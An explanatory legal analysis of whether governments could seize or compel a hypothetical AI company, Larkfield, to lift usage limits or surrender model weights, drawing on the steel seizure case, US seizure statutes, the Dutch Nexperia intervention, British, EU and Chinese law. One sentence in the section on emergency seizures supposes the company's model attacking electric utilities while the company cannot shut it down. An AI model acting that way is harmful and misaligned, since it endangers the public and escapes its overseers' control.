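Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that Truman was carrying out the will of Congress. Congress had ordered and funded a huge rearmament program, American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea, and making weapons required steel. Truman had also reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress had done nothing. After the ruling, the steelworkers struck for 53 days, and Truman did not seize the mills again.

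### Jackson's three categories

Black's opinion makes the law look simpler than most of his colleagues thought it was. Judges now rely more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who measured a president's power by what Congress had done.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A seizure of Larkfield that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the act, expressly or by implication | At its greatest. A challenger has a heavy burden | Larkfield refuses a valid order under a statute that provides for seizure |
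| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" | Officials hold a data center for three days to stop an attack that no statute anticipated |
| Expressed a contrary will, even by implication | At its lowest. The president has only the powers that Congress cannot control | The president ignores the conditions in the seizure statutes because they are too slow |

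Jackson put the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had set out ways to seize or condemn plants and to deal with strikes, and Truman had chosen a different one.

Suppose Larkfield refuses to drop its usage limits, and the president, without citing a statute, sends an official to run the company. The government would argue that Congress has never considered the seizure of an AI company, so the order falls in the zone of twilight. Larkfield would argue that Congress has addressed the seizure of defense suppliers in general and attached conditions that the president did not meet.

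Larkfield has the stronger case, but its weak point is that the 1947 votes that hurt Truman were about strikes, while Larkfield's dispute is about a contract. Congress let the DPA's requisition title lapse in 1953, but letting a power expire is a less definite refusal than voting it down. Larkfield would have to rely mainly on the seizure statutes that are still in force. Justice Tom Clark, who cast the sixth vote against Truman, would have found those statutes enough. He thought that a president has extensive power in a grave emergency but must follow any procedure Congress has set for that kind of crisis.

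The government would also point out that Larkfield is already a defense contractor. Truman's lawyers had relied on President Roosevelt's seizure of a strikebound aircraft factory, North American Aviation, in June 1941. Jackson had defended that seizure as Roosevelt's attorney general. In 1952 he wrote that it was no precedent for seizing the steel mills, partly because the aircraft company had binding contracts to supply the government. Larkfield has such a contract too, but it contains the usage limits, so the government would be seizing the company to escape the contract rather than to enforce it.

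Larkfield would find it harder to challenge a seizure in an emergency. Suppose its model has started attacking electric utilities from a rented data center, and the company can't or won't shut it down. Several of the justices who ruled against Truman left open whether a president could act alone in such a case. Justice Harold Burton said he wasn't deciding what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack. Justice Felix Frankfurter also left open whether a president could order a brief seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. An order to hold the data center for 72 hours would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld, and it might expire before a judge could rule.

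The New Republic goes much further, proposing an executive order over AI companies that could last for a year and be renewed on national security grounds. It calls this an inherent emergency power that Congress could override. Unlike Frankfurter's hypothetical seizure, which would stop unless Congress acted, the order would continue unless Congress ended it. Because the president could veto a bill to end it, opponents might need two-thirds of both houses.

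The government would benefit from holding the company during a lawsuit, even if it eventually lost. Truman had the steel mills for eight weeks, and the companies then got the same mills back. An official who held Larkfield for that long could copy the weights on the first day. A judge could order the government to delete its copies, but Larkfield would have trouble proving that none remained. Larkfield would therefore need a restraining order within hours, and its lawyers would probably prepare the papers before any official arrived.

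### Railroads, telephones and a mail-order company

Truman's lawyers argued that earlier presidents had seized businesses without asking Congress. Frankfurter went through the record and found little support for this. President Wilson seized eleven industrial facilities around the First World War, and each time he at least claimed to act under a statute. Roosevelt made twelve seizures before Congress gave him a general wartime power in June 1943. Three of these had a basis in existing law, and six others came after Congress had declared war. The remaining three, all between June and December 1941, had no basis in existing law and came before Congress declared war.

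The largest takeover was of the railroads. In December 1917, with freight cars jammed around the eastern ports, President Wilson took over the network under a 1916 law that let the president seize transport systems in wartime. The railroads' own staff kept running the trains under a federal director general. A March 1918 law based the companies' compensation on their earlier profits. The government returned the lines in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion on them.

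In July 1918, Congress authorized Wilson to take the telegraph and telephone systems as well. Wilson put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge of them, and Burleson raised rates. South Dakota tried to enforce its own limits on telephone rates, but in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919) the Supreme Court ruled against the state because the federal government was running the lines. The government returned the lines to their owners that summer. The case suggests that a federal official who ran Larkfield under a valid statute could escape some state AI laws as well as the company's own usage limits.

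Under the Radio Act of 1912, each radio station's license already allowed the president to close the station or let the government use it in time of war, public peril or disaster, on payment of just compensation, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The Navy took over the country's commercial stations in April 1917 and kept them until 1920. Navy leaders wanted a permanent monopoly, but Congress refused to grant one.

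The seizure of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company, is the closest precedent for a fight with an unwilling owner. The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey a War Labor Board order about its union contract. In April 1944, soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. The government soon returned the property, but the dispute continued, and in December the Army took over Ward stores and warehouses in seven cities.

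The 1943 law covered facilities equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of articles useful to the war. Ward argued that a shop produces nothing. A federal trial judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed him two to one, reasoning that production could include distribution. The Army returned the properties in October 1945, and the Supreme Court then vacated the appeals court's ruling without deciding who was right. So there is no binding decision on how far such wording extends beyond factories, and Larkfield would have to argue over very similar wording.

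### The seizure laws still in force

Frankfurter counted at least 16 times between 1916 and 1952 that Congress had authorized presidents to seize production, transport, communications or storage facilities, always with conditions. Most of those laws have expired. Three of those still in force could matter to an AI company.

| Law | When the president can use it | What the government can take | Main limits |
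|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816) | A supplier refuses or fails to fill a formal order. No war is needed | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that supplier | Covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces or the atomic program. Congress must have notice of orders above $25 million |
| Industrial mobilization law (10 U.S.C. 4882, formerly 2538) | War, or imminent war, and the plant refuses an order | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or "necessary supplies" | Ordinary peacetime needs are not enough |
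| Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606), for radio | War, threat of war, disaster or another national emergency | Radio stations, and some devices usable for navigation | The president must proclaim the emergency, except when acting to preserve neutrality |
| Section 706, for wire communication | War or threat of war involving the United States | Facilities for communication by wire | Ends at most six months after the war or threat |

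All three require the government to pay for what it uses.

Section 18, which the U.S. Code prints under *Utilization of industry*, is the most useful to the department because it applies in peacetime and has no expiry date. If the DPA lapses on December 11, the department could still place orders under section 18. President George H. W. Bush set a precedent in January 1991, during the DPA's Gulf War lapse, when he issued an executive order delegating the power to place section 18 orders.

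The president, or an official acting for him, must first decide that national security requires prompt delivery of the goods. The order must tell the supplier that it falls under section 18, so the department could not place an ordinary DPA order and then invoke section 18 when Larkfield refused. If the supplier then refuses to give the order priority, misses the deadline or delivers goods of the wrong quality, the president can take immediate possession. Willful refusal is a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

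An order for priority service would probably fail because section 18 refers to "articles or materials" and does not mention services, and Larkfield provides a service when it answers requests. Congress added services to the DPA's allocation clause in 1991 but not to section 18, which it had amended only a year earlier.

A copy of the weights looks more like an article. The department could ask for the files on a drive, and courts in commercial cases have often treated software sold on a disk as goods. Larkfield could not easily refuse on the ground that it never sells copies, because section 18 treats a facility as capable of filling an order if it already produces the item, or if the president decides that it could readily convert to producing it. Larkfield produces weights whenever it trains a model. Section 18 therefore gives the department a better argument for the weights than the DPA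 does. It may even help the department obtain a retrained model, since the president could find that the present one was easy to convert.

Larkfield's best reply would be that Congress had never authorized anyone to buy a company's weights. Section 18 covers only goods whose procurement "has been authorized by the Congress exclusively for the use of the armed forces." The department would cite its budget for AI, and Larkfield would answer that Congress had approved that spending for AI services.

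At the low estimate of $11.5 million for a copy, the order would also fall below the $25 million threshold, and the department could place it without telling Congress. If the price might run to billions, the department would have to notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house could pass a resolution of disapproval. The resolution would probably have no force, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot block executive action on its own. But the department would still have to explain itself to Congress and wait, unless a court struck down the whole requirement along with the one-house veto.

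The next dispute would be over which building to seize. Section 18 lets the president take a facility "of such person," meaning the supplier that failed to fill the order. Larkfield's offices clearly qualify, but its 50,000 chips are in data centers owned by two cloud firms that have not refused any order. The government could argue that Larkfield operates its share of the machines and that this is enough, because the statute refers to placing orders with a person "operating" a plant. The cloud firms would argue that the plant is theirs and that officials could not take over Larkfield's share without interfering with other tenants.

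Even a successful seizure under section 18 would not satisfy the fifth demand. The government may run the facility only to produce the articles it requires. Once it had copied the weights, it would have little reason to keep running the facility. Section 18 would also not let an official choose Larkfield's next product or chief executive.

The industrial mobilization law in the U.S. Code applies more broadly, to "necessary supplies for the armed forces." These could include an AI model, but the department would still have to persuade a court that training one is "manufacturing" and that a data center is a "plant." Judges disagreed about such words in Montgomery Ward's case.

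The harder condition to meet is war, which Congress last declared in 1942. Frankfurter did not count Korea, because he thought only Congress could put the country at war. Jackson accepted that a state of war may exist without a declaration, but he found it alarming that a president might gain control of industry at home by sending troops abroad. A court would probably accept that the condition was met if American forces were in heavy fighting. A president could also say that war was imminent, and judges would be reluctant to contradict him. Competition with China over AI would not be nearly enough without a military crisis.

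### Data centers as communications facilities

As written in the U.S. Code, Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president take control of radio stations in a national emergency such as a flood, but of wire facilities only if there is a war or a threat of war. Congress added the power over wire facilities in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section more broadly, as letting the president take control of wire or radio facilities in "wartime" or a "national emergency."

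AI data centers communicate mainly by cable, so the government would need the wire provision. It could argue that requests to Larkfield's model and the model's answers travel by cable, and that the Communications Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services incidental to transmission. Larkfield would reply that a data center exists to compute and that the cables are incidental to the model. On the government's reading, almost any building with an internet connection, including a bank or a hospital, would be a communications facility. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, although it might let officials take over the network equipment that links a data center to its customers.

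The radio provision's clause on devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles does not cover server racks. Computer chips do emit stray signals in that range, but the device must also be suitable as a navigational aid from more than five miles away, and server racks are not. Congress rewrote the clause in 1951 to stop enemy aircraft from navigating by American transmitters.

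If section 706 did apply, the government might not need to run the whole facility. A Department of Justice opinion on radio stations concluded that a president who could take over a station could instead control it just enough to block messages harmful to national security. By the same reasoning, officials who could seize a data center could leave Larkfield in charge and cut off particular customers.

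### The emergency economic powers law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has some of the broadest wording in federal law. Its section titled *Presidential authorities* allows the president to "direct and compel" or prohibit the use or transfer of property in an emergency. But this power covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the threat behind the emergency must come wholly or largely from outside the United States.

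Congress dealt with taking ownership separately. Since 2001, IEEPA has let the president confiscate property when the country is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. He can take it only from foreign persons, organizations or countries that he finds took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, President George W. Bush used this power to confiscate Iraqi government money that had been frozen in American banks. The power does not cover Larkfield, which is an American company and has not taken part in any attack.

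The government might try to get around this through Larkfield's investors. Suppose a foreign state's investment fund owns 5 percent of the company, or 5.6 million shares worth $2.8 billion. The fund's shares are foreign property, so in a qualifying emergency the president could freeze them and stop the fund from voting. The freeze would not let the government vote the shares itself. It also would not give the government Larkfield's weights, because a shareholder owns shares in a company and not the things the company owns.

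Courts have weakened this defense by reading "any interest" broadly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they let the government freeze the assets of American charities that it linked to foreign terrorists. An administration with evidence that a hostile government secretly benefited from Larkfield's property might be able to freeze that property too. This could soon shut down Larkfield's service by leaving the company unable to pay for its chips. But freezing an asset does not let officials use it, and in the tariff case the Supreme Court had just refused to read a major unmentioned power into IEEPA's general wording.

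Export controls can also give the government a good deal of control over a company without taking possession of it or paying rent. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including the company's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible, though he thinks the facts remain murky. But such an order can only restrict who uses a model. It would not make Anthropic build anything or give the military access.

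### What an official would actually hold

Suppose Congress passes a law that removes all these doubts, and an official takes possession of Larkfield. She holds the offices, the computers in them, the records and the passwords. If the law covers the company's data, she also holds the weights. She can delete the usage limits the same day.

She can't force the staff to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a law that in practice let the state punish workers who quit while owing their employer money. The government respected this rule when it seized plants in wartime. The 1943 law made it a crime to organize a strike at a government-run plant, but not for a worker simply to leave. After coal miners walked out of government-run mines in 1946, the Supreme Court upheld heavy penalties against their union for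 defying a court order. Larkfield's engineers could avoid such penalties by resigning one at a time.

Truman could count on the steelworkers because the seizure was partly for their benefit. The union had accepted the wage board's proposals, and its members stayed at work when the government took over. Larkfield's employees might agree with the founders about weapons and surveillance. Many could find another job within days, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. They could lawfully take their general skill and experience with them, though not the weights.

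Much of that knowledge may never have been written down. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that this tacit knowledge is one reason a leading lab is fragile under coercion. A steel mill's value lay largely in its furnaces, which would still be there after a takeover, but an AI company also depends on people who know why the last training run failed, which data to leave out and what to try next.

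Suppose 300 of Larkfield's 900 employees leave, including most of those who train models. The remaining 600 could probably keep the present service running, since that takes fewer rare skills than making a new model. The next model might arrive a year late or never. The department could accept that loss if it only wanted to use today's model for a particular operation, but not if it wanted to stay ahead of China, because the company would soon fall behind.

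Security rules could drive out more people. A government that took over a lab for military reasons would probably want staff with clearances, which foreign citizens generally cannot get. The June order cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from two of the company's models. An official who ran Larkfield on similar terms might dismiss some of the engineers she most needed.

Paying for chips would be another problem. Larkfield's 50,000 rented chips cost $2.4 million a day, and the cloud firms would expect payment on time. A law that gave the government possession of a facility might not let it spend the company's money. This would matter at Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. An official who could not spend that money would have to pay the suppliers out of a federal budget.

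The suppliers might also leave. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, which is set at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, having several suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has. But an official running the company would have to keep all of them cooperating.

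She would have some leverage over the cloud firms. They are large government contractors, and as long as the DPA remained in force, the department could place rated orders with them for the computing capacity it needed. But it could do that without seizing Larkfield.

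## Compulsory powers outside the United States

An official who had taken over Larkfield could send rated orders to American cloud firms, but not to a factory in China. The Dutch government faced a similar limit in 2025, when it intervened in Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Before the dispute, it produced silicon wafers mainly in Germany and Britain, then cut them into chips that it packaged and tested in Malaysia, the Philippines and the Chinese city of Dongguan.

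### The Dutch order

The trouble began in December 2024, when the US Commerce Department put Wingtech on its Entity List, an export control that cuts companies off from many American products and technologies. On September 30, 2025, the department extended the restrictions to Nexperia and other foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).

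On the same day, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, invoked the Goods Availability Act. No minister had invoked it since it became law in 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

The act exists to keep goods available in case of war, the threat of war or related emergencies. In its original form, printed in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), it lets a minister order whoever holds the goods to:

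- leave them as they are, where they are and in the same use, unless the minister permits a change
- make particular changes to them, or let the government make the changes
- stop consuming or processing them without permission
- keep them in good repair

"Goods" in the Dutch act includes intangible property, so the act covers patents and probably model weights. An order can require action outside the Netherlands. The state must compensate owners for their losses. If a company disobeys, the minister can have the work done at the company's expense, and the company's staff must help. American law gives a president no comparable power over a company's engineers.

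Under this wording, a Dutch minister could probably forbid Larkfield from deleting its weights or sending them abroad. The power to order changes might also cover retraining. But the minister must consider the order necessary to keep the goods available in an emergency, and a model that refuses to choose targets is still available for other work.

Karremans used only part of this power. He could block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European company, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reports that, for up to a year, Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide could not change their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel without permission. Normal production could continue.

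In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), Karremans accused the chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) reported that Zhang had planned to ship machines out of Germany and Britain and transfer patents to China.

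Accounts differ on how far the United States influenced the decision. Karremans told parliament that he acted without instructions from any other country. But Orrick, citing the Dutch court's decision, reports that American officials indicated in June that Zhang would probably have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption from the new export rule.

### The court that removed the chief executive

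The minister's order let him block actions at Nexperia, but it did not put anyone new in charge. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run, did that after some of Nexperia's executives petitioned it on October 1. By October 7, it had suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia to an administrator.

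The Dutch government calls the case "completely separate" from its order. Wingtech disagrees, and in its appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court it cites a letter the ministry sent the judges on October 1 and alleges that Karremans tried to influence them, according to The Edge Singapore. Just Auto reports that Wingtech also objected that the judges first ruled without hearing its side.

The two measures at least had separate legal effects. When Karremans later suspended his order, the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. Wingtech lost control of Nexperia mainly through ordinary company law, although the government got its veto from an emergency law.

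Dutch law could therefore meet the fifth demand, control of the company, more easily than the other four, but only if a court had good reason to doubt how the company was run. Moving assets to the chief executive's own firm gives a court such a reason, but refusing a defense contract on ethical grounds probably doesn't.

### China's export ban and the split

China responded on October 4 by banning Nexperia's Chinese arm and its subcontractors from exporting certain products, according to GPS Daily's *Chipmaker Nexperia says banned from exporting from China*. The chips were cheap, but carmakers could not finish cars without them, and Honda and Volkswagen had to slow or pause production.

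The governments eased their measures within weeks. On November 1 the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports, and China later exempted chips for civilian use, according to TechInformed's *China eases Nexperia chip export curbs for civilian use*. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. On November 19 Karremans suspended his order but did not revoke it.

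Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations remained split, and Sterling and Meijer reported in February 2026 that shortages were still affecting carmakers. Each side blames the other, though on either account the Dutch headquarters in Nijmegen was not running the plant in Dongguan. Wingtech complained in its half-year results that Nexperia's Dutch entity had stopped sending wafers to China, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The officials the Dutch court appointed say Wingtech and local managers took over the Chinese subsidiaries.

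The dispute then led to lawsuits in China and the Netherlands. In May, Wingtech disclosed a lawsuit in China under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. Wingtech sought 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and an end to the Dutch measures. If the defendants could not end them, it wanted Nexperia's shares for free. A court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia sued Wingtech in the Netherlands in early November for an estimated $2 billion.

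On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan, with fines of up to €300 million if it disobeyed. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The court also let its appointees look for investors to take a majority or minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech accused them of proposing a split that would leave Wingtech with the Chinese companies and give outsiders control of the rest. The officials deny trying to divide the company. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost in Dongguan.

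An AI company that delays customers' work to obey its own government could be sued for the delay abroad. Section 707 of the DPA protects Larkfield from such lawsuits in American courts, but a Chinese court would have no duty to apply that section.

An AI company would split differently, though. Neither half of Nexperia could easily replace the other's factories, but if Larkfield kept a copy of its weights in a foreign data center, managers there could keep selling the current model without headquarters for as long as they had chips and electricity. The government that seized the headquarters would get most of the researchers, and so a better chance of building the next model, but it would not have sole control of the current one. To get sole control, it would have to act before a copy left the country, and sending weights abroad takes far less time than shipping machines. Karremans kept his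 order secret for 12 days, until others disclosed it, but even a few hours' warning could give a company enough time to send its weights abroad.

### Britain's emergency regulations and steel act

Britain intervened in Nexperia before the Dutch did. In November 2022, ministers used the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to make the company sell 86 percent of a chip plant in Newport, Wales. The act applies when someone acquires a stake in a business or its assets, so it would be of little use against founders who have controlled their company from the start.

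The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. It lets the government make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament can do, including requisitioning or confiscating property "with or without compensation." An emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. The need must also be urgent, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to meet it.

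The regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. They expire sooner unless both houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. They can't ban strikes or conscript anyone into the armed forces, and they can't change the Human Rights Act, which normally entitles an owner to compensation. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

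A disagreement about usage limits would not meet this test, but a cyberattack that was shutting down hospitals might. Ministers could then requisition a copy of the weights of a model that could find the flaw the attack exploited. The fourth demand is probably the easiest to meet under the 2004 act, because the act's wording on property is so broad. The 30-day limit would also matter less for weights than for a truck or a warehouse, because the government would have to return those but might keep its copy of the weights unless the regulations required officials to delete it.

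The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 is the better model for the fifth demand. In April 2025, Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, was considering closing the company's two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain. Jingye had stopped buying enough raw materials to keep them running, and a blast furnace that goes cold may never work again. The government recalled Parliament for a Saturday sitting, and the bill became law the same day.

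The act lets the business secretary direct a steel company to keep using its equipment if the company has stopped or may stop using it and the public interest requires its continued use. If the company disobeys, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and run the equipment themselves. Individuals who disobey can go to prison for up to two years. Jingye kept its shares when the act took effect but no longer decided whether the furnaces kept running. The government spent more than £200 million on raw materials, wages and other costs in about the first six months.

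Parliament took one day to pass an act giving British ministers much the same control over steelworks that President Truman sought over American mills in 1952 without a statute. The act covers only steel, so ministers would need another for AI, but British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. A government with a reliable majority could therefore take control of an AI company without buying it, as long as the important parts were in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent, Alphabet, owns data centers in many countries, so a minister who directed the London company might control the researchers' employer but not the computers they use.

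### Europe's priority-rated orders for chips

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 borrowed the idea of the rated order from the United States but surrounded it with many more conditions. The governments of the member states, acting through the Council on a proposal from the European Commission, must first declare a semiconductor crisis. They can do this only if two things are true:

- Serious disruption to the supply or trade of chips is causing significant shortages.
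- The shortages are keeping critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products, to an extent that would seriously harm those sectors.

The Commission can then order certain chipmakers to accept an order and fill it first, at a fair and reasonable price.

| | US rated order | EU priority-rated order |
|---|---|---|
| When officials can use it | At any time, for an approved program | Only during a declared chip crisis |
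| Who issues it | Authorized officials, including contracting officers | The European Commission |
| What it covers | Goods and services of nearly every kind | Chips and the products needed to make them |
| Who must obey | Any company capable of filling the order, with exceptions | A limited group of chipmakers |
| Main penalty | A fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Daily payments of up to 1.5 percent of average daily turnover |
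| Use | About 300,000 a year by the Defense Department | None during the Nexperia shortage |

The limited group consists mostly of plants that have a special status under the act and firms that accepted this duty in return for public money. It can also include a European chipmaker that has received a priority order from a foreign government. If the Pentagon made a plant in Germany serve it first during a European shortage, the Commission could send the plant its own order, and two customers would then have a legal right to be served first.

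Like the DPA, the EU Chips Act protects a supplier from liability to customers whose orders it delays to fill a priority order. A supplier can ask to be excused from a priority order if it lacks the capacity or if the order would be an unreasonable economic burden.

The EU did not declare a crisis in 2025. Doing so would probably not have helped carmakers much, because the missing step was packaging at a factory in Dongguan, China, where the Commission has no authority.

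The Chips Act could help with only the first demand, priority service, and only indirectly. The Commission could get chips to a hospital system or a defense contractor sooner, but it could not make Larkfield answer the contractor's requests. It could not obtain many advanced AI chips either. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those in Taiwan, and the plant it is building in Dresden is for older types used in cars and industry. A separate EU emergency law from 2024 lets the Commission ask companies in other industries to give priority to crisis goods, but they can decline. Governments that want more must use national laws like the Dutch one.

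### What Chinese law requires and what firms do

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the statute that foreign governments cite most often. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but they must return the property and pay for any damage. The law does not mention software or model weights. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of companies and individuals.

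Lawyers disagree about how much this requires of companies. In 2018, the telecommunications company Huawei gave American regulators a declaration in which two lawyers from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not let the government force Huawei to install back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the statutory limits mattered little, because no Chinese court or other institution could be relied on to enforce them against the security agencies. Clarke's point matters more for an AI company. Larkfield's best defenses in the United States depend on a judge willing to rule against the government, and if Clarke is right, it could not rely on finding one in China.

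Under China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, once the state formally orders a mobilization, the government can requisition equipment, facilities and other property from companies and individuals, but it must return what it can and pay compensation. The government can then also require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform civilian defense work, with exceptions. China could therefore order engineers to keep working, which the Thirteenth Amendment would forbid in the United States. China has not ordered a general mobilization under this law.

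Much less is known about how these powers are used in practice. An American official told reporters in June 2025 that the AI company DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. The official did not publish proof, and willing support would be cooperation rather than compulsion. Chinese military procurement notices have mentioned DeepSeek's models, but they don't show that anyone ordered the company to do anything, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and anyone, including an army unit, can download them.

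The Nexperia case is better evidence of how China acts when it wants something from a company quickly. The commerce ministry stopped exports from the Dongguan plant four days after the Dutch order and later decided which chips could leave. China did not requisition the plant or mobilize anyone.

The fourth demand is the easiest for China to meet. Companies that publish their models' weights have already met it. For other models, an intelligence agency could privately ask for a copy, and the company would have a vague duty to help and little chance of stopping the agency in court. The demand for a retrained model has weaker legal support, because Article 7 does not clearly require a company to build something new, but the company would probably find it hard to refuse in practice too.

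### What foreign investors can claim

Investment treaties limit all these powers, and domestic law can't remove that limit. Many countries have signed treaties that let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration. The treaty between China and the Netherlands, printed in Tractatenblad's *Agreement on encouragement and reciprocal protection of investments* (2002), allows expropriation only if it is in the public interest, follows domestic legal procedures, does not discriminate and comes with compensation. It covers shares, patents, know-how and goodwill, so it would protect most of the value of an AI company.

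Compensation is the investment's fair market value immediately before the expropriation, plus interest. It must exclude any change in price caused by advance knowledge of the expropriation. American rules under the Takings Clause are similar, but an investor who distrusts the host country's judges can take a treaty claim to independent arbitrators instead.

Wingtech gave the Dutch government formal notice of a dispute on October 15, 2025, and is seeking up to $8 billion (Sterling, 2026, *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure*). The maximum is about 24 times Nexperia's 2024 profit of $331 million. Legal experts doubted that Wingtech would recover the full amount, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. In August 2026, Wingtech said it might still start further proceedings under the treaty.

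The Netherlands never took ownership of Nexperia, so Wingtech would have to show an indirect expropriation. Arbitrators have usually required a "substantial deprivation" of the investor's rights, such as the loss of day-to-day control. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?* considers this claim doubtful for the minister's order, because he had not blocked or reversed a decision. It describes as somewhat stronger the claim that the Netherlands broke its promise of "fair and equitable treatment" by stretching a wartime law, though the legal standard for that claim is also high.

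The court's measures did deprive Wingtech of control. The government argues that those measures were separate from its order, but this argument is less useful in arbitration because international law treats a country's courts as part of the state. However, suspending an executive over a conflict of interest is ordinary judicial work, and arbitrators seldom treat it as expropriation unless the proceedings were seriously unfair. Wingtech's complaint about the ministry's letter to the judges could therefore matter more in arbitration than the order itself.

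This treaty also contains no national security exception for the Netherlands to rely on. The Netherlands could still plead necessity, but according to Wolters Kluwer it would have to show that it faced a grave and imminent danger and had no less restrictive way of meeting it.

Treaties would protect only some of an AI company's shareholders. Suppose a Singaporean fund owns 5.6 million of Larkfield's shares, and the US government takes the whole company. The shares were worth $500 each before the government threatened Larkfield, but an American court awards only $350. The fund could seek the remaining $150 a share, or $840 million, under the trade agreement between the United States and Singapore, but Larkfield's American founders could not. GIC, Singapore's state investor, has put money into Anthropic and might be able to bring such a claim. But the Singapore agreement, unlike the Dutch treaty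 with China, exempts measures a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and the United States would certainly invoke that exception.

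## Pressure without a formal order

Officials can often get what they want from a company without using a legal power. Baker points out that merely having an authority available gives a government leverage, because a company that might lose in court has a reason to settle first. In 2001, Bayer cut the price of Cipro by almost half after American officials threatened to override its patent, though they never did so.

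### What makes a threat effective

Larkfield could show a judge a signed DPA order with a delivery date, but a threat may be one sentence at the end of a meeting. If Larkfield gave in to the threat, the only record might be an amended contract signed by both sides.

How well a threat works depends on what the company would lose if officials carried it out. Suppose an AI company called Larkfield earns $400 million a year, including $17 million from the defense department and $100 million from firms that also sell to the military. The department wants Larkfield to drop its usage limits.

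The government could threaten to use the DPA to order the service without Larkfield's limits. Under such an order, Larkfield would lose its limits but still collect its usual price. Giving in to the threat would have much the same result, so Larkfield may as well wait for the order and contest it.

The department could instead threaten to blacklist Larkfield and press other military suppliers to drop it, which would put $117 million a year at risk. Even if Larkfield saw only a one-in-three chance that the department would do this and win in court, its expected loss would be $39 million a year. Giving in would not directly reduce its revenue, though some of its engineers might quit. Threatening to drive away a company's customers can therefore put more pressure on it than threatening to compel its service.

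### The ultimatum to Anthropic

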